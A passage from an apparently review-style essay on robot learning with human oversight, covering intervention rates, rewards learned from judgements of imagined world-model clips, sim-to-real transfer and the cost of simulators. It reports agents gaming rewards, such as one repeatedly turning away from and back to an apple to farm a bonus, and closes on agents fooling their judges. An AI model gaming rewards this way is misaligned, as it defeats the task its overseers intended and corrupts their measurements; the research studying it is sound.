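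The module then selects a goal for the robot from a memory of 120 to 240 pairs of states for each task. Each pair contains a state from an earlier episode and a much better state that the robot reached later in the same episode. The module finds the pair whose first state looks most like the present one and uses the second state as the goal. A separate recovery policy produces eight actions towards that goal. The resulting experience joins the training data, and a person can still take over if the recovery fails.

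Deng and colleagues tested the system on five tasks with a real arm, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard.

| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | none |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The paper reports an 8.6% relative improvement in success over HIL-SERL, from 81% to 88%, which is 7 percentage points. Each method had 100 test episodes, 20 per task, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The difference on every task was only one or two episodes. The fall in the intervention rate is better supported, since it appeared on all five tasks and the rates cover three training runs.

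### What an intervention rate leaves out

The intervention rate leaves out the time a person spends watching the robot and resetting the task between attempts. At a rate of 14.6%, the supervisor still has to watch the other 85.4% of the steps. The 14.6% also excludes any corrections people made in the earlier episodes used to build UniIntervene's value model, memory and recovery policy.

A robot that learns slowly can even have a lower intervention rate than one that learns quickly. If a person steers for 600 steps and the robot masters its task in 3,000, the rate is 20%. If another robot needs the same 600 steps of help but takes 6,000 steps to learn, its rate is 10%, although its supervisor had to watch for twice as long. The total hours a person spent with the robot would be a fairer measure, similar to the capability per human-hour that *Physical AI* recommends.

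The rate also depends on how readily the operator steps in. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested HIL-SERL again on the same model of arm. HIL-SERL's intervention rate was 63.1% for wiping a whiteboard, compared with 30.5% in the first study, and 76.6% for folding a towel, compared with 49.8%. UniIntervene's rate for the whiteboard was 10.9% in both papers. The tasks may have differed in detail, but variation this large makes it unsafe to compare rates from different studies.

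### Can the person leave?

Liu et al.'s AutoSERL system replaces the supervisor's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. As the robot practises, the software compares the position of its arm with a moving section of the demonstrated path. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, the software steers it back to the nearest point, provided that point lies ahead. If the arm stops making progress near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it back to a safe position and replays the part of the demonstration that makes contact. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of these corrections, the software stops correcting it so that it can find better ways to do the task than the one it was shown.

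After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a plug in 50 out of 50 attempts. The same learning algorithm with 20 demonstrations and no corrections never succeeded. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL. In these comparisons, however, every attempt began from the same arrangement. People had less to do, but they still supplied the reward by marking whether the robot had succeeded.

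The rules worked less well on other tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested AutoSERL, people still had to control the arm for 14.3% of the steps, and the trained policies succeeded 73.7% of the time. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without grasping it. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path and continued without the ring, because its rules check only where the arm is.

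UniIntervene++ gives the robot more kinds of help and learns when to use each. A scheduler chooses between three controllers: the policy being trained, one that steers the arm towards a demonstrated path, and a program that locates the objects and carries out a planned sequence of movements and grips. The scheduler receives a small penalty for using either form of help. To keep the scheduler from depending on help, the system regularly makes the policy work alone for a while, and lengthens these periods after several good results in a row.

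On five tasks, with 60 test episodes each, the method succeeded 89.7% of the time on average, compared with 83.7% for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. People controlled the arm for only 0.77% of the training steps, but a person or one of the automatic helpers was in control for 56% of them. The robot therefore still needed a great deal of correction, nearly all of it from software. Without the planning program, success fell to zero on both of the tasks where the team tried removing it, so the method suits tasks that engineers can already break down into steps.

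As the policy improved, it needed less help of any kind. During training on the ring task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%, and its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

People supervised the robot throughout these experiments. In the ring task, they controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes of training. Lin and colleagues report that people took over mainly in the early stages, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. These interventions were therefore the hardest part of the supervisor's job to give up. The supervisor also had to stay alert for two hours with almost nothing to do, and Anthropic's testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as a session went on. Deng and colleagues state that human supervision remains important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures that their recovery policy can't resolve.

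## Can people judge imagined behaviour instead of real behaviour?

Supervisors have to stay beside a robot early in training because that is when it makes its most dangerous mistakes. Several research teams have tried moving those mistakes into a world model, a simulator learned from recorded experience. The cleaning robot's owner could then watch a generated video of it driving off the top stair and mark this as unsafe, while the real robot stood still. The approach has four steps:

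1. Someone records experience in the real environment, and a world model learns from it to predict what the robot will observe after each action.
2. The world model generates behaviour, and people judge it.
3. A reward model trains on their judgements.
4. Only then does the robot act for itself. It imagines the results of many sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

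### Searching for useful questions

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. It searches the world model for four kinds of behaviour to show people, which the team illustrated with a racing game:

- Uncertain behaviour, on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down.
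- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward. The car follows the road round a bend. If the person sees something wrong with such a clip, the reward model has been overrating it.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward. The car leaves the road as fast as it can, which an agent seeking reward would seldom do.
- Novel behaviour, unlike anything the person has already judged. The car stays still, because it was moving in most of the earlier data.

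For each kind, ReQueST looks for the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how uncertain, good, bad or novel the sequence is, and p(τ) is how likely the world model considers it. A low λ allows strange but informative clips, and a high λ keeps them realistic.

The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns to predict the probability of each label. In a navigation test, these labels gave rewards of 1, 0 and −10. A step with a 30% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore had a predicted reward of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the agent would choose a neutral step instead.

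In that test, the agent trained from one corner of a square map, near its goal, then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour during training never learned about the trap, and their agents never reached the goal in the new setting. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) reports that this agent completed the task roughly 60% to 80% of the time.

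The clips with the highest predicted reward also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted even higher rewards for going further in that direction. ReQueST then showed the user a clip of the far corner, and the user's label of "neutral" corrected the error.

The navigation test left out the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand and let each query place the agent anywhere on the map. ReQueST also had no advantage when the agent started from the same corner in training and testing. The racing game was more demanding, since the world model had to learn from images. ReQueST again beat the methods that used real behaviour, and removing the lowest-reward clips hurt performance most. Computer programs stood in for human users in all of these experiments.

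### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring, with instructions to go everywhere and do as many things as possible without falling. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings for the world model. Judging imagined behaviour took only another ten hours. For each of 700 clips, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment, high when it was near an apple and as low as possible when it was too close to the edge.

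The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors making mistakes while recording. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

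The form of feedback made a large difference. When people used the labels good, neutral and unsafe instead of drawing curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success.

In a second version, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena, so it learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements.

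The agent found a different loophole, in a bonus the researchers had written themselves. The bonus was meant to reward eating an apple, so it was given when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away and looked back, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

Planning was also slow. An episode that took a person about 15 seconds took the agent about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines simulating its options in parallel.

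### Comparing imagined clips

Labelling every moment of a clip is laborious, so *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) uses preference comparisons instead. The agent plans in rounds, keeping the best imagined action sequences and generating similar ones for the next round. The method saves some sequences from every round, so it needs no extra computation to get a varied set of clips for comparison.

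In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons made by a program, the new method's agent succeeded every time after 30 training episodes, while PEBBLE's needed 200. But the new method had already used 1,000 episodes to train its world model, and PEBBLE had used only 150 for unsupervised practice, so the new method needed more experience in total (1,030 episodes against 350). The extra experience may be worthwhile if the same world model later serves many users, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

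A method called DROPJ relies on a person to find informative behaviour. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested it on the same racing game as ReQueST. A person drives the imagined car with the arrow keys, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. All the clips for the comparisons come from ten 30-second drives.

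ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each clip on the team's computer. The version they used for comparison needed 75 clips, which took about 242 minutes of computing, plus 102 minutes of labelling. DROPJ needed five minutes of driving and about 66 minutes to answer 500 comparisons. A person could do something else while ReQueST computes, but would have to keep coming back because each round of clips depends on the previous answers.

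To isolate the effect of the driving, the team also combined it with ReQueST's good, neutral and unsafe labels. The agent scored higher than with ReQueST's own clips, but this gain is much less clear than the saving in time, because each method had only ten test drives and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

### Adding a reason to a preference

DROPJ also records why a person prefers a clip. It first asks whether each clip is safe, and asks for a preference only if both are. The answers become a label between 0 and 1:

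| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

If a person prefers the first clip because the car in the second drives onto the grass, the label is 1. If they prefer it because its car covers more road, the label is 0.75. An ordinary comparison would label both answers 1.

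The label replaces μ₁ in the usual preference loss, and μ₂ is 1 minus the label. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability P(1 ≻ 2) equals the label. For a label of 0.75, this happens when the first clip's total reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the second's, and training shrinks any larger gap. For a label of 1, training keeps widening the gap without limit. A label of 1 also gives a stronger initial push. When the model still predicts 50%, the push is proportional to 0.5 for a safety reason and 0.25 for an ordinary one.

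Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a similar argument as proof that the reward model prioritises safety. The argument shows that safety answers influence training more, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stay on the road. The scheme also treats any two unsafe clips as equally bad, so directly comparing a clip of the car brushing the kerb with one of it driving deep into the grass doesn't help the reward model learn which is worse.

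In the tests, giving reasons significantly reduced the time the car spent on the grass and added less than a second to each answer. The agent trained with reasons slowed down before bends, where agents trained on plain preferences sometimes slid off, but it earned less reward than an agent trained on preferences that allowed ties. A standard agent trained with the true reward scored about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

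One person gave the feedback for the main experiments. A second person relabelled all the comparisons for DROPJ, and the agent trained on those labels scored about 2,086 and never touched the grass in ten drives. Excluding comparisons that either person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of those involving an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. These results are encouraging, but two people are too few to show how well most users would do.

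DROPJ tolerated random answers to 60% of the comparisons between safe clips, because such an answer cannot move the label outside 0.25 to 0.75. It was much more sensitive to mistakes about safety, and failed when more than about 15% of the comparisons with an unsafe clip had wrong answers.

### When one danger competes with another

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. It required 60 imagined drives and 1,500 comparisons, which took nearly four hours to answer. Each reason had its own weight, and if a clip showed several dangers, only the most serious one counted.

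Here, reducing the weight for ordinary reasons to 0.75 no longer made the car safer overall. It hit fewer cars but spent more time on the grass and drove over more potholes. One reason is that a clip may end before the car reaches an obstacle it is heading towards. People rejected such clips because of safety, but the scheme counted their reason as ordinary.

The team therefore started with all the weights at 1 and lowered some of them slightly:

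- With grass at 0.98, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more often to keep its distance from them.
- With potholes and cars both at 0.98, it almost never left the road but hit more of both.
- With only cars at 0.98, it hit more potholes as well as more cars, because collisions pushed it into them.

Such small changes may matter because a label of 0.98 limits the reward gap to about 3.9, whereas a label of 1 sets no limit. The weights let an owner choose which danger matters most, but finding good values took repeated test drives, some of which would have ended in collisions if the car had been real.

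### Who records the danger?

The agent can avoid accidents while it learns from imagined behaviour, but the world model needs data that shows what an accident looks like. ReQueST's racing data came from random driving, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that collecting such data may involve unsafe states. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives themselves, mostly careful but with some deliberate mistakes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the world model for one task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, needed 2,500 episodes of curiosity-driven exploration. All of these data were collected in simulation, where no one could get hurt.

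People can sometimes record near misses instead. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had often been close to the edge, which people could mark as unsafe without seeing a fall. Similarly, the cleaning robot's owner could steer it along the landing and mark anything within half a metre of the stairs as unsafe.

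This doesn't work for dangers that give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the robot lets go. They suggest recording drops with plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises to porcelain. They also suggest recording people doing their usual work, which would add no new risk. But careful cleaners rarely put a wet mop near an electrical outlet, so their recordings would contain few examples of what the robot most needs to avoid.

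### When the model imagines success

A world model trained on few failures can generate clips that mislead the person judging them. If the real robot would drop a cup but the clip shows it keeping its grip, even an honest and careful person will approve the clip.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a world model predicts success for actions that fail in reality. They adapted a released model to their laboratory using only successful attempts by a real robot arm to pick up a cup and put it down. For 65 of 71 action sequences that had failed on the real arm, the model's predicted ending was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure exaggerates the problem. In a smaller test with 15 failures, it classed 13 predictions as successes, but a majority of three human judges still judged 8 to be successes, about half.

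*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), by contrast, reports that a world model adapted to a task using only successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. However, a model can generate some convincing failures and still fail to predict the ones that a particular action would cause.

Xu and colleagues corrected their model by causing failures on purpose. They took successful attempts, changed the actions partway through (for example, by loosening the grip or letting go early), and ran the new versions on the real arm. After training on 90 of these failures and some successes, the model predicted success for 10 of 30 new failures, compared with 27 for a model trained only on more successes. The human judges saw no successes in the corrected model's predictions for the 15 failures they rated.

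A model may also learn more from deliberate failures than from accidental ones. In a simulated test, training on 140 deliberate failures increased the gap between the values the model predicted for successful and failing actions to 0.124. Training on the same number of failures from a robot's own attempts increased it to only 0.014, although the two sets also differed in other ways. But the correction for cups didn't clearly carry over to cubes, so a robot might need new failures for each kind of object. Collecting 90 failures is practical when the robot only drops cups, but not when it falls down the stairs each time.

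Failures from a conventional simulator could supply some of this experience. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a world model on simulated failures helped it reconstruct videos of real failures more accurately.

### Beyond the recordings

Even a world model with good data on failures is reliable only in situations similar to those in its recordings. The agent reaches new situations as it learns, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed world model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. Each prediction also builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate. Replanning from a fresh observation every few steps limits this, but it doesn't help if the next few steps are dangerous.

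People also give the least feedback on situations that the world model predicts badly. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to understand. In DROPJ, both people skipped 172 of the 600 comparisons, partly because the world model had generated things that made no sense. The reward model therefore learns little about these situations, or learns that they are harmless.

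People also can't rely on the world model to check a finished agent. Rahtz and colleagues hoped to do this, but their model's predictions didn't stay coherent for a whole episode. They instead chose the settings for their reward model by testing agents in the actual arena, which they admit wouldn't be possible in a real-world task.

A safer agent could treat its own uncertainty as a warning. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied filters that use a world model to override dangerous actions. They warn that these filters can confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Their filter, which they tested on a real robot arm, treats high uncertainty as a hazard and steers the robot back towards familiar situations. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, such a robot will also avoid unfamiliar situations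 that are harmless.

Another option is to check the predictions while the robot is running. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. It can respond only to errors the robot has already observed, so it is better suited to gradual changes, such as a floor becoming slippery, than to sudden ones, such as a drop at the top of the stairs.

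## When is real exploration worth more than pure simulation?

A learned world model is reliable only in situations similar to the recordings it was trained on. Engineers can also build an older kind of simulator from equations for gravity, friction and collisions. It can simulate the cleaning robot falling down the stairs even if no robot has ever done so, and can repeat the fall a million times without damaging a real robot.

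Researchers can also simulate the person who judges the robot, using a script or an AI model, whether or not the robot itself is simulated. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do backflips from the researchers' own judgments, while the Open Ant learned on a real floor from a reward that software calculated. The RLSF experiments simulated both the robot and the judge. A study can therefore provide good evidence about real physics and none about real people, or the reverse.

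### Why train in a simulator?

Walking is one of simulation's clearest successes. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a humanoid robot's walking policy entirely in a simulator and ran it on ten real robots with no further training. The simulator produced years of experience in a few hours by running thousands of robots at once. For example, 4,000 simulated robots moving at normal speed would collect more than two years of experience in five hours.

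Figure trained one policy to control many simulated robots with slightly different physical properties, over varied ground and through trips, slips and shoves. This technique is called domain randomisation. With enough variation, the real robot should behave like another of the simulated ones. Figure also gave the real robots a fast controller that corrects errors in the motors' force. The company published no count of falls, so its account shows that direct transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

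The amount of variation in simulation affects how well a policy works on a real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) compared a walking policy trained in 128 varied simulations with one trained in 8,192. The two did about equally well in the simulator, but on a real four-legged robot the policy trained in 128 simulations was less stable and earned much less reward.

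Simulators also save people's time. The software tracks every object's position, so it can detect whether an attempt succeeded and reset the scene for the next one. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this to train a robot arm in 100 simulated scenes. A language model turned task descriptions into layouts, and other software generated the objects and backgrounds. The starting policy, trained on real demonstrations, succeeded in 21.7% of its attempts on a real arm. After reinforcement learning in the generated scenes, it succeeded in 75%.

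Choi and colleagues argue that training a general policy on a real robot can make it less general, because researchers can set up only a few real scenes and the policy specialises in those. When they trained on 50 scenes instead of one, success in unfamiliar scenes rose by 24.7 percentage points. This supports training in many scenes, but the comparison used only simulated ones.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot learning as a whole to follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating text and then improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Imitation alone had left the models confidently wrong about things they didn't know, and Vedder thinks robots that learn by imitation are similarly unreliable. People can't correct a robot on every new task, so Vedder is highly confident that robots will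 practice in conventional simulators built from real scenes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial effort of this kind, which turns one real task into many simulated variations.

The comparison with language models is imperfect because a program can check the answer to a sum exactly, while a simulator can check a grasp only against its approximation of friction.

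### What simulators leave out

The simulation gap, also called the reality gap and reviewed in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), tends to be smaller for walking than for handling objects. The study with the four-legged robot also included a robot arm and a model race car, and all three machines performed worse in reality than in simulation. The arm found a cube and reached for it but often failed to lift it, partly because the simulator didn't capture how the gripper's fingers press on the cube. The car could park in the simulator, but on a real floor it often overshot.

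A difference of a few millimetres can determine whether a grasp works. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports tests of a simulation-trained policy with the table raised by 6 millimetres. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper and no further training, those figures were 63.3% and 16.7%. As with the Open Ant, better hardware made up for part of what training had missed.

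Some objects are so hard to simulate that researchers substitute something simpler. For a robot pushing task, *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) simulated a towel and a squashy ball as pucks. In another task, the robot hammered a nail into a board, and no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduced the real impact.

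A good score in simulation doesn't show how much worse a policy will do on a real robot. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) compares a policy that learned directly from simulated camera images with one trained by the usual two-phase method. The two had similar success rates in simulation, and both picked up a real cube every time. But with four unfamiliar objects, the directly trained policy succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and the two-phase policy in 50.0%. The gap between simulation and reality can be much wider. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five simulation-trained policies averaged 25% over four tasks on a real arm, and hung a mug on a rack in only one of ten attempts.

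Engineers can simulate only what they think of. To simulate an office, they would need to include people who leave drawers open, unplug the robot to charge a phone, and step backwards without looking. They would also have to predict how people change their habits around a robot, which nobody can observe until a robot is there.

### The same task with and without simulation

In *SimLauncher*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared all three options on one task, putting a banana on a kitchen scale. They trained a policy in a simulated copy of the workspace, then ran it on the real arm until it had succeeded 20 times. They used these successful attempts, along with simulated ones, as demonstrations for training a new policy on the real arm with reinforcement learning. At each step, the simulation-trained policy and the new policy each proposed an action, and the robot usually took the one its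 critic rated higher.

The simulation-trained policy alone succeeded in about 75% of real-world attempts. After about 38 minutes of real-world training, the combined method succeeded every time. Two other methods, RLPD and IBRL, were trained only in the real world, with 20 human demonstrations each. IBRL also uses a policy that copies the demonstrations. The table gives every method's success rate when the combined method first reached 100%.

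| Task | Real training time | RLPD, real only | IBRL, real only | Simulation, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a scale | 38 minutes | 20% | 58% | 100% |
| Put toast in a toaster | 42 minutes | 47% | 53% | 100% |
| Lift a can with a robot hand | 20 minutes | 65% | 82% | 100% |

The real-only methods might have caught up with more training time. HIL-SERL, which adds human corrections, reached 100% success on many tasks after one to two and a half hours. The training times leave out the work of building the simulated workspace. The objects and backgrounds never changed, and people still reset the scene and marked each success.

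More simulated data would probably not have replaced the 38 minutes. A policy that copied 20 human demonstrations succeeded in 65% of attempts. With simulated demonstrations, the success rate was 45% for 20, 70% for 100, and only 75% for 1,000.

On the hammering and pushing tasks, and on a fifth task of inserting a table leg, policies trained only in simulation did poorly, even with varied physics. Yin and colleagues assumed that their simulator still had the general plan right. In simulation, the robot learned a value V for each state, which measures how promising that state is. During real practice, it earned

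r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the present state and s′ is the next one. If a movement raises the value from 0.40 to 0.50 and γ is 0.99, the robot gets an immediate bonus of 0.095. The simulated values direct it to raise the hammer and bring it down on the nail, and real practice teaches it how hard to swing. The robot also planned only one to four steps ahead, relying on the simulated values for everything later.

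The method reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at inserting the table leg within two. It located objects by colour or printed markers, so it hasn't yet been shown to work from raw camera images, and tuning it for real robots took a lot of time.

Practice on the real robot can also ruin a policy that was trained well in simulation. The critic learned its estimates in the simulator, so it overrates some actions on the real robot. The policy shifts towards those actions, which takes the robot to states the critic has had even less training on, where its estimates are worse. As and colleagues call this a downward spiral. They let the critic adjust before the policy changes much by updating the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. If each update removed a tenth of the critic's error, 90% would remain after one update but only 12%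 after 20.

None of their three robots improved without this change, but with it the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of real training. It also helped to keep the simulated data in the training mix at first and to reuse data from earlier real runs. The team did more than 100 real training runs, which is better evidence than most robot studies provide. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

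### How much real data is enough?

Other studies have compared simulated and real demonstrations, without any real-world trial and error. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot completed 43.3% of its attempts after training on 100 simulated demonstrations and 46.7% after training on 100 real ones. When the team moved the robot, the table or the objects, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for one trained on 100 real demonstrations. The policy trained in simulation had eight times as much data, but one of simulation's main advantages is that more data is easy to produce.

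*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports 79.2% success on real robots for a policy trained in simulation, compared with 31.3% for a well-known model trained on real data. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

A mixture of real and simulated data usually works best. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm learned to move a chess king. Policies trained first in simulation did better than policies that weren't in all five comparisons, and by a wide margin when there were few real demonstrations. In *InstructMove* (2026), a robot lifted the right object in 11 of 50 attempts after 200 real demonstrations, and in 18 of 50 after the same 200 plus 2,000 simulated ones. The mixture also did better than the simulated demonstrations alone.

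*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the order of training matters too. A policy first trained only on real demonstrations learned almost nothing from more than three million steps of simulated reinforcement learning. Policies whose initial demonstrations included simulated ones learned efficiently, and they did better on the real robot if training kept using real demonstrations throughout.

### Ninety-six real robots

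Another way to get more experience is to use more robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, up to 96 two-armed robots shared one policy. One of their five tasks, putting a phone and its accessories into a box and closing it, takes two to three minutes.

People first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, which people marked as successes or failures. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. In a test with 16 robots, removing this search cut the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

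Training with 96 robots raised the success rate for packing the phone from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 attempts on two robots that had contributed no training data. Skilled operators controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time. Training with 16 robots reached 86.7%, and training with eight made the policy worse. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets produced both more data and more varied data, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

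The 96-robot run took one working day and produced 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. Thirty faults, from exhausted memory to broken sensors, took up only 1.3% of the robots' time because the other robots kept working. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, and someone had to mark each one and reset the scene. If that took half a minute per attempt, it would keep 12 people busy all day, and others had to watch for safety.

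The study shows that real practice can make a robot very reliable at a long task, but it doesn't show that simulation would have failed, because it didn't include a policy trained in simulation. The robots learned by copying their own successes, so the method depends on a policy that already succeeds fairly often and can fail safely.

### Replacing the person who judges

A scripted judge usually uses the true reward to pick the better clip. Researchers can use it for hundreds of runs without the mistaken button presses, fatigue, delays or changes of mind that come with human judges.

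Random mistakes are the easiest of these human traits to allow for. If people give the wrong answer with probability e, the measured difference between two similar clips shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers, or 1.6 times as many if 10% are wrong and 2.8 times if 20% are.

Christiano and colleagues tested their 2017 method with answers from people and, separately, from a script. On most Atari games, human answers worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of scripted answers, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. By the formula above, an error rate of about 11% would explain that loss. The team suggested that the contractors' inconsistency with one another and their uneven pace, which led too many answers to cover similar behaviour, could also have contributed.

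People sometimes did better than the script. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk faster from human comparisons, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, while the script used only the official reward. Similarly, a script can check that the cleaning robot has put a mug on the shelf, but it can't check whether the owner minds the scratches.

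Fatigue is harder to imitate than random error. As Anthropic's testers tired, they erred towards approval, and collecting more answers from tired people wouldn't cancel out those mistakes. *B-Pref* includes scripts that give wrong answers, skip questions or weight the end of a clip most heavily. These make the test harder, but researchers still have to guess how often real people do the same. The guess matters most for safety, since wrong answers about unsafe clips harmed DROPJ far more than wrong answers about ordinary preferences.

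Most scripted tests also omit the delay in human feedback. A script answers before the robot's next movement, so a method can appear safe even though a real supervisor would still be looking at the scene when the robot moved.

Other methods have also been tested with both scripted and human feedback. The methods of Muslimani and Taylor and of Anand and colleagues did well with scripts and then with people. ReQueST's labels of good, neutral and unsafe worked when they came from scripted users but hardly at all when they came from real ones. However, the real users were judging a harder environment, so the poor result may not have been due to them.

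Scripts therefore seem adequate for testing which of two algorithms learns faster, but they are a poor guide to how many hours of human time an algorithm will need or how safe it will be with a tired supervisor.

### When a simulator pays for itself

Suppose training the cleaning robot on a new task takes 10 hours in a real office, at $90 an hour for the robot and its supervisor, and causes an average of $100 in damage. Each task then costs $1,000. Suppose also that a simulator costs $20,000 to build, and that each task trained with it costs $300, including a short check on the real robot. Simulation saves $700 per task, so it pays for itself after 20,000/700, or about 29 tasks.

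The table shows how this changes with the simulation gap and with the risk of a serious accident. Each extra hour of real training costs $100, made up of $90 for time and $10 for damage.

| Assumption | Real only, per task | With simulation, per task | Simulation pays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1,000 | $300 | 29 tasks |
| Closing the gap takes 2 more real hours | $1,000 | $500 | 40 tasks |
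| Closing the gap takes 5 more real hours | $1,000 | $800 | 100 tasks |
| Closing the gap takes 7 more real hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | Never |
| Real training adds a 1% risk of a $200,000 accident | $3,000 | $300 | 8 tasks |
| The same risk remains after simulated training | $3,000 | $2,300 | 29 tasks |

A large gap can make the simulator not worth its cost, even if the robot learns something from it. The calculation also assumes that one simulator serves every task. If each task needed another $500 of modelling, as it might when the robot has to handle new objects, the simulator would take 100 tasks to pay for itself. Generated scenes like those of Choi and colleagues are meant to reduce this cost.

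Simulation makes more sense for tasks that need a lot of practice. At $90 an hour, the 660 robot-hours spent on packing phones would cost $59,400, so a $20,000 simulator would pay for itself on that task alone. But the simulator would have to reproduce how a cable bends and how a phone slides into a tight box, which simulators do worst.

A rare but severe accident can favour either simulation or real exploration, depending on whether the simulator includes the danger. If it does, the accidents can happen in simulation, which then pays off after 8 tasks. If nobody thought to simulate water reaching an electrical outlet, the robot won't have learned to avoid it before entering the office, and simulation loses its advantage. The robot could even be more dangerous than one trained under supervision in the office. If its risk were 1.5% instead of 1%, simulation would cost $3,300 per task and never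 pay off.

Averages are also a poor guide when one accident could injure someone or end the project. If each task carries a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 29 tasks is 25%. The owner is unlikely to know the risk is 1%, because 29 tasks without an accident would still be compatible with a risk of nearly 10%.

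## Can AI assistance stretch human judgement without letting the agent fool the judge?

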